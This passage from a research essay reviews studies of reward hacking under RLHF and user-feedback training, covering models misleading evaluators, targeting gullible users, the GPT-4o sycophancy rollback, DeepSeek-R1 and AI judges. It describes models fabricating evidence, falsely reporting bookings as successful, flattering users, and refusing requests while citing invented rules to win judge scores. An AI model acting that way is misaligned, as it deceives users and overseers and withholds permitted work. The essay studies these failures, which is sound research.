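| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after tuning. The models' accuracy barely improved in any of the three settings. After tuning with the task-specific reward model, evaluators did worse than if they had guessed between the two answers.

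The untuned reading model already fabricated evidence, but the evidence was sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant, and the model sometimes started by defending one answer and ended by defending the other. Tuning made the fabrications more convincing and the arguments more consistent. The tuned coding model's incorrect programs were harder to read and could pass every test an evaluator wrote, although training did not use those tests.

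By the formula given earlier, raising the share of wrong answers that people accept from 41 to 65 percent could take as little as 0.12 nats. Even very light tuning could therefore have an effect this large if the reward directly favored getting wrong answers accepted. Wen and colleagues also tuned models on true correctness, and those models got more answers right and misled people far less often with their wrong ones.

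### A dispute about the reading task

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, examined the code and found two serious problems with the reading task. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, but the training code cut them off after a few hundred, and GPT-4o judged that 86 to 88 percent of the shortened passages lacked the information needed to answer the question. The reward models received no passage, so they couldn't recognize the right answer. Since the policy usually couldn't find that answer either, training could reward little except an argument that sounded good.

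A rerun of the setting that uses the general reward model switched to Llama 3.1, let the model reason before answering, and gave both the policy and the reward model the full passage. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent during tuning, whereas in the original experiment it fell from about 52 to about 50 percent.

Chandna and colleagues attribute the original reward hacking entirely to the missing text, but one of their tests contradicts this. When they kept the new model and the reasoning but removed the text again, accuracy stayed near chance, yet the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy did not return. Restoring the text explains the large gain in accuracy, but accuracy must have stopped falling because of the new model or the reasoning. Chandna and colleagues also did not repeat the human study, so they can't rule out that the arguments for wrong answers still became more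 persuasive.

The original researchers replied that limited information was part of the design, since real evaluators often can't check everything. That is true of many evaluators, but it doesn't justify hiding the passage from the policy. Writers on oracle AI worry about cases where the oracle knows more than the evaluator. Neither experiment tested this, because the original hid the passage from both the policy and the evaluator, and the rerun showed it to both.

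The programming task comes closer to it. The criticism of this task is milder. The experiment's code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which might have favored dense, unreadable programs. Chandna and colleagues did not rerun it. The programming result is the better evidence that tuning can make errors harder for people to find, although the task involved only 10 evaluators and a reward that counted only the easiest tests.

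### Training on users' ratings

Paid raters usually judge answers to other people's questions, while users judge answers to their own. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that user feedback therefore favors sycophancy more, because people who share the mistake in a prompt will tend to prefer answers that repeat it. A model can also learn more about a user from their conversation than about a rater outside it.

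Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied this with simulated users in four settings:

| Setting | What the simulated users rewarded | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy chat | Support for a harmful wish, such as gambling | To encourage it |
| Booking a ticket when the booking tool fails | Hearing of no error | To claim success, or to steer the user away from booking |
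| Advice about a risky action | A good experience after taking the action | To leave out the drawbacks |
| Political questions | Agreement with the user's ideology | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

Williams and colleagues started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a chat model with safety training. In each round, the model held 160 conversations per environment, and another language model, playing the user, rated its replies from 1 to 10. The top sixteenth of conversations counted as thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down. They then trained the model with KTO, a relative of DPO that learns from individually rated answers rather than pairs. They set KTO's penalty weight to 0.1 and repeated the process until ratings leveled off.

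Harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme as training went on. The starting model had rarely behaved this way, although it often agreed with users about politics and gave some bad advice about risky actions. Training can reinforce only what a model already does, but selection by rank doesn't need a fully harmful reply to start from. If no reply encourages gambling, the one that discourages it least may still get a thumbs-up, and the next round starts from a model trained on that reply. Williams and colleagues likewise suggest that KTO is good at finding subtle changes to acceptable replies that raise the rating.

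Repeated training can also change a model a lot. If each round made the model copy the top-rated sixteenth of its output exactly, a kind of reply could become up to 16 times as common after one round and about a million times as common after five. Williams and colleagues got similar results, more slowly and less reliably, with a method that only imitates the best conversations.

The advice setting most closely resembles an oracle, because the answer changes what the user does and the user's experience affects later ratings. Williams and colleagues guaranteed an incentive to encourage the harmful action by making it turn out pleasantly in the simulation, which they acknowledge is unrealistic. In the therapy setting, they told the rating model that the user wanted approval for the harmful behavior. The experiments therefore show that models learn to exploit such incentives when they exist,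 but not how often real users create them.

### Behavior aimed at a few users

Most real users would presumably not reward a therapist for encouraging an addiction. Williams and colleagues therefore divided the therapy users into "gameable" ones, who reward encouragement, and others, who reward good advice. Even when only 2 percent of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage harmful behavior in that group while treating nearly everyone else appropriately.

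In the first version of the experiment, the gameable users' profiles described them as gullible or overdependent on the chatbot. In another version, with an even mix of users, the profiles differed only in that gameable users liked red and the others liked blue. The model learned to use this cue too, and did so faster than with gullibility. Williams and colleagues suggest that the word "gullible" may have made the model more careful and so slowed its discovery of harmful replies.

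When gameable and non-gameable users opened with identical messages, the model had to tell them apart from the rest of the conversation. It behaved harmfully in 75 percent of conversations with gameable users and 20 percent of conversations with the others. If only 2 percent of users were gameable and these rates stayed the same, about 93 percent of the harmful conversations would involve users who don't reward harmful behavior, so training would presumably make the model more cautious. Williams and colleagues also expect the rates to depend on the mix of users. Targeting a small minority precisely probably requires a clear cue.

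Such targeting is hard to detect. Scores on standard sycophancy and toxicity benchmarks often changed little even when every user was gameable, and did not change when 2 percent were. Mixing safety data into training improved the benchmark scores but reduced the harm only a little, even when safety data made up 75 percent of the training data.

Williams and colleagues also had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking setting, this stopped the model from falsely telling users that their bookings had succeeded. Instead, the model learned to discourage users from booking, for example by raising doubts about the weather at their destination.

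### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o that OpenAI finished releasing in ChatGPT on April 25, 2025. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them toward impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on April 28.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including an extra reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company had said it focused too much on short-term feedback.

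Changing the mix of rewards can greatly change a model's behavior at the same optimization pressure, so knowing how far developers pushed a model isn't enough to predict what it will do. As an invented example, suppose the main signal scores a flattering answer 1 point below an honest one, user ratings score it 2 points above, and the reference model flatters 20 percent of the time. If user ratings supply 20 percent of the reward, the flattering answer scores 0.4 points lower overall, and at β = 0.1 the tilted policy flatters in about 0.5 percent of answers. If they supply 40 percent, the flattering answer scores 0.2 points higher, and at the same β the policy flatters in about 65 percent of answers.

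User approval also influenced the decision to release the update. Some expert testers felt the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, its other evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model liked it. OpenAI released it because of those users' reactions, which made the release a second round of selection by user approval. A KL penalty doesn't restrain this kind of selection.

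OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, which suggests that the behavior wasn't entirely new. It didn't publish rates of sycophancy from before and after the update, or measure how much optimization the update involved. Its account doesn't imply that the model planned its effect on users. The case is good evidence that a real training process can amplify flattery enough for a developer to withdraw a model, but it provides little evidence about how the model produced the flattery.

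### The short preference stage in DeepSeek-R1

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the model's second reinforcement learning stage lasted 1,700 steps and used preference rewards only in the last 400, because DeepSeek found that more steps with those rewards may lead to reward hacking. DeepSeek did not use learned reward models for reasoning tasks, because it had seen them lead to reward hacking during large-scale training.

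The judge in this case was ultimately another AI, DeepSeek-V3, which compared each pair of answers four times, in random order. DeepSeek kept only the pairs with a clear difference and used the resulting 66,000 to train a reward model for helpfulness. To keep that model from scoring answers higher just for being long, DeepSeek made sure the chosen and rejected answers had similar lengths overall.

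The KL penalty probably did little to limit the preference stage. In the first stage, DeepSeek set the penalty's weight to 0.001 and replaced the reference model every 400 steps, and it kept most of these settings for the second stage. At that weight, a divergence of 10 nats from the reference model lowers the reward by only 0.01 points. The number of steps was a more important limit. 400 steps would cover about 205,000 answers at the first stage's batch size of 512, including some answers to reasoning problems.

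A short training stage protects best against exploits that start out rare, because these take many steps to become common. It protects less against flattery or false confidence, which a model may already show in a large share of its answers. DeepSeek reports no rates for such behaviors, so its account supports only the general claim that a learned judge becomes less reliable as training against it continues.

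### Longer training against AI judges

In March 2026, Liu and colleagues at Meta and Yale reported on much longer training against AI judges. They trained for up to 1,200 steps, with at least 1.2 million answers in total, and used no KL penalty by default. Preliminary experiments had already produced answers designed to get high scores, so the researchers added a rule and other safeguards to the gold judge's prompt. One policy still learned the trick described earlier of refusing a request, citing an invented rule and praising its own refusal.

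The trick also worked on a judge the policy had never trained against. Arena-Hard is a benchmark that by default uses GPT-4.1 to compare answers. On its creative writing questions, the policy, which started as the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, beat Gemini 2.0 Flash's baseline answers about 90 percent of the time. It ranked above much stronger models, including OpenAI's o4-mini.

Of the cases here, this one looks most like a strategy. The answer has three parts that support one another, and the policy adapts the invented rule to each request. But the parts are familiar, since chat models often refuse requests, cite policies and comment on their own answers. The simple REINFORCE model predicts a late, sudden rise in gold scores for any rare answer that scores well, so the rise seen here need not mean that the policy discovered something. The answer's success with GPT-4.1 may only reflect a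 weakness that the two judges share.

### Habit or strategy

An amplified habit is enough to explain all of these results, which fits Turner's argument that reinforcement doesn't require a model to aim at reward. The programs that passed evaluators' tests came from training that rewarded passing simple tests, and the evaluators wrote simple tests. Even to target individual users, a model doesn't need a theory of who is easily influenced, since a learned association between red and encouragement worked just as well.

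Planning should be most useful in longer conversations, where an early reply can set up a later one. Williams and colleagues trained on conversations of up to 10 turns and saw no significant increase in harm compared with conversations of one or two turns. This is only slight evidence against strategic behavior, because the training was unstable and may have been too weak to teach a strategy.

The best evidence for strategy comes from the private reasoning that Williams and colleagues let a trained model write before replying. They gave it two versions of the same user, one with gameable traits and one with non-gameable traits. Its reasoning often included plans to manipulate or deceive the gameable version, nearly always for the user's supposed benefit. In rare cases the reasoning included a harmful motive without that justification. Training had not included this kind of reasoning, so it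 had not directly rewarded the model for writing such plans.

Those plans might still be explanations for replies the model would have given anyway. Williams and colleagues call the pattern "RL-induced motivated reasoning" and note that a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer. The booking results are also ambiguous. The model was told in its instructions that users couldn't see error messages and wouldn't know about an error unless it mentioned one. A model would need this information to plan a deception, but not if it had merely learned to leave out bad news.

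The distinction between a habit and a strategy is not always clear. A model must infer what a user believes to agree with the user's mistake, so even a habit of agreeing can depend on a detailed representation of the user. The habit becomes a strategy only if the model also compares possible answers by their predicted effect.

A better test would change what a model believes about its judge without retraining it on the new judge's scores. If the behavior is a strategy, it should change to suit the new judge, whereas a habit should continue even when the judge stops rewarding it. The experiments on OpenAI's o3 described earlier used this approach and found that behavior followed the grader more closely late in training, but that run trained capabilities, not preferences. An easier version could use the red and blue users. If a user likes red but clearly wants honest advice, a model with only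 the color habit would still encourage the harmful behavior, while one that predicts the user's reaction would not.
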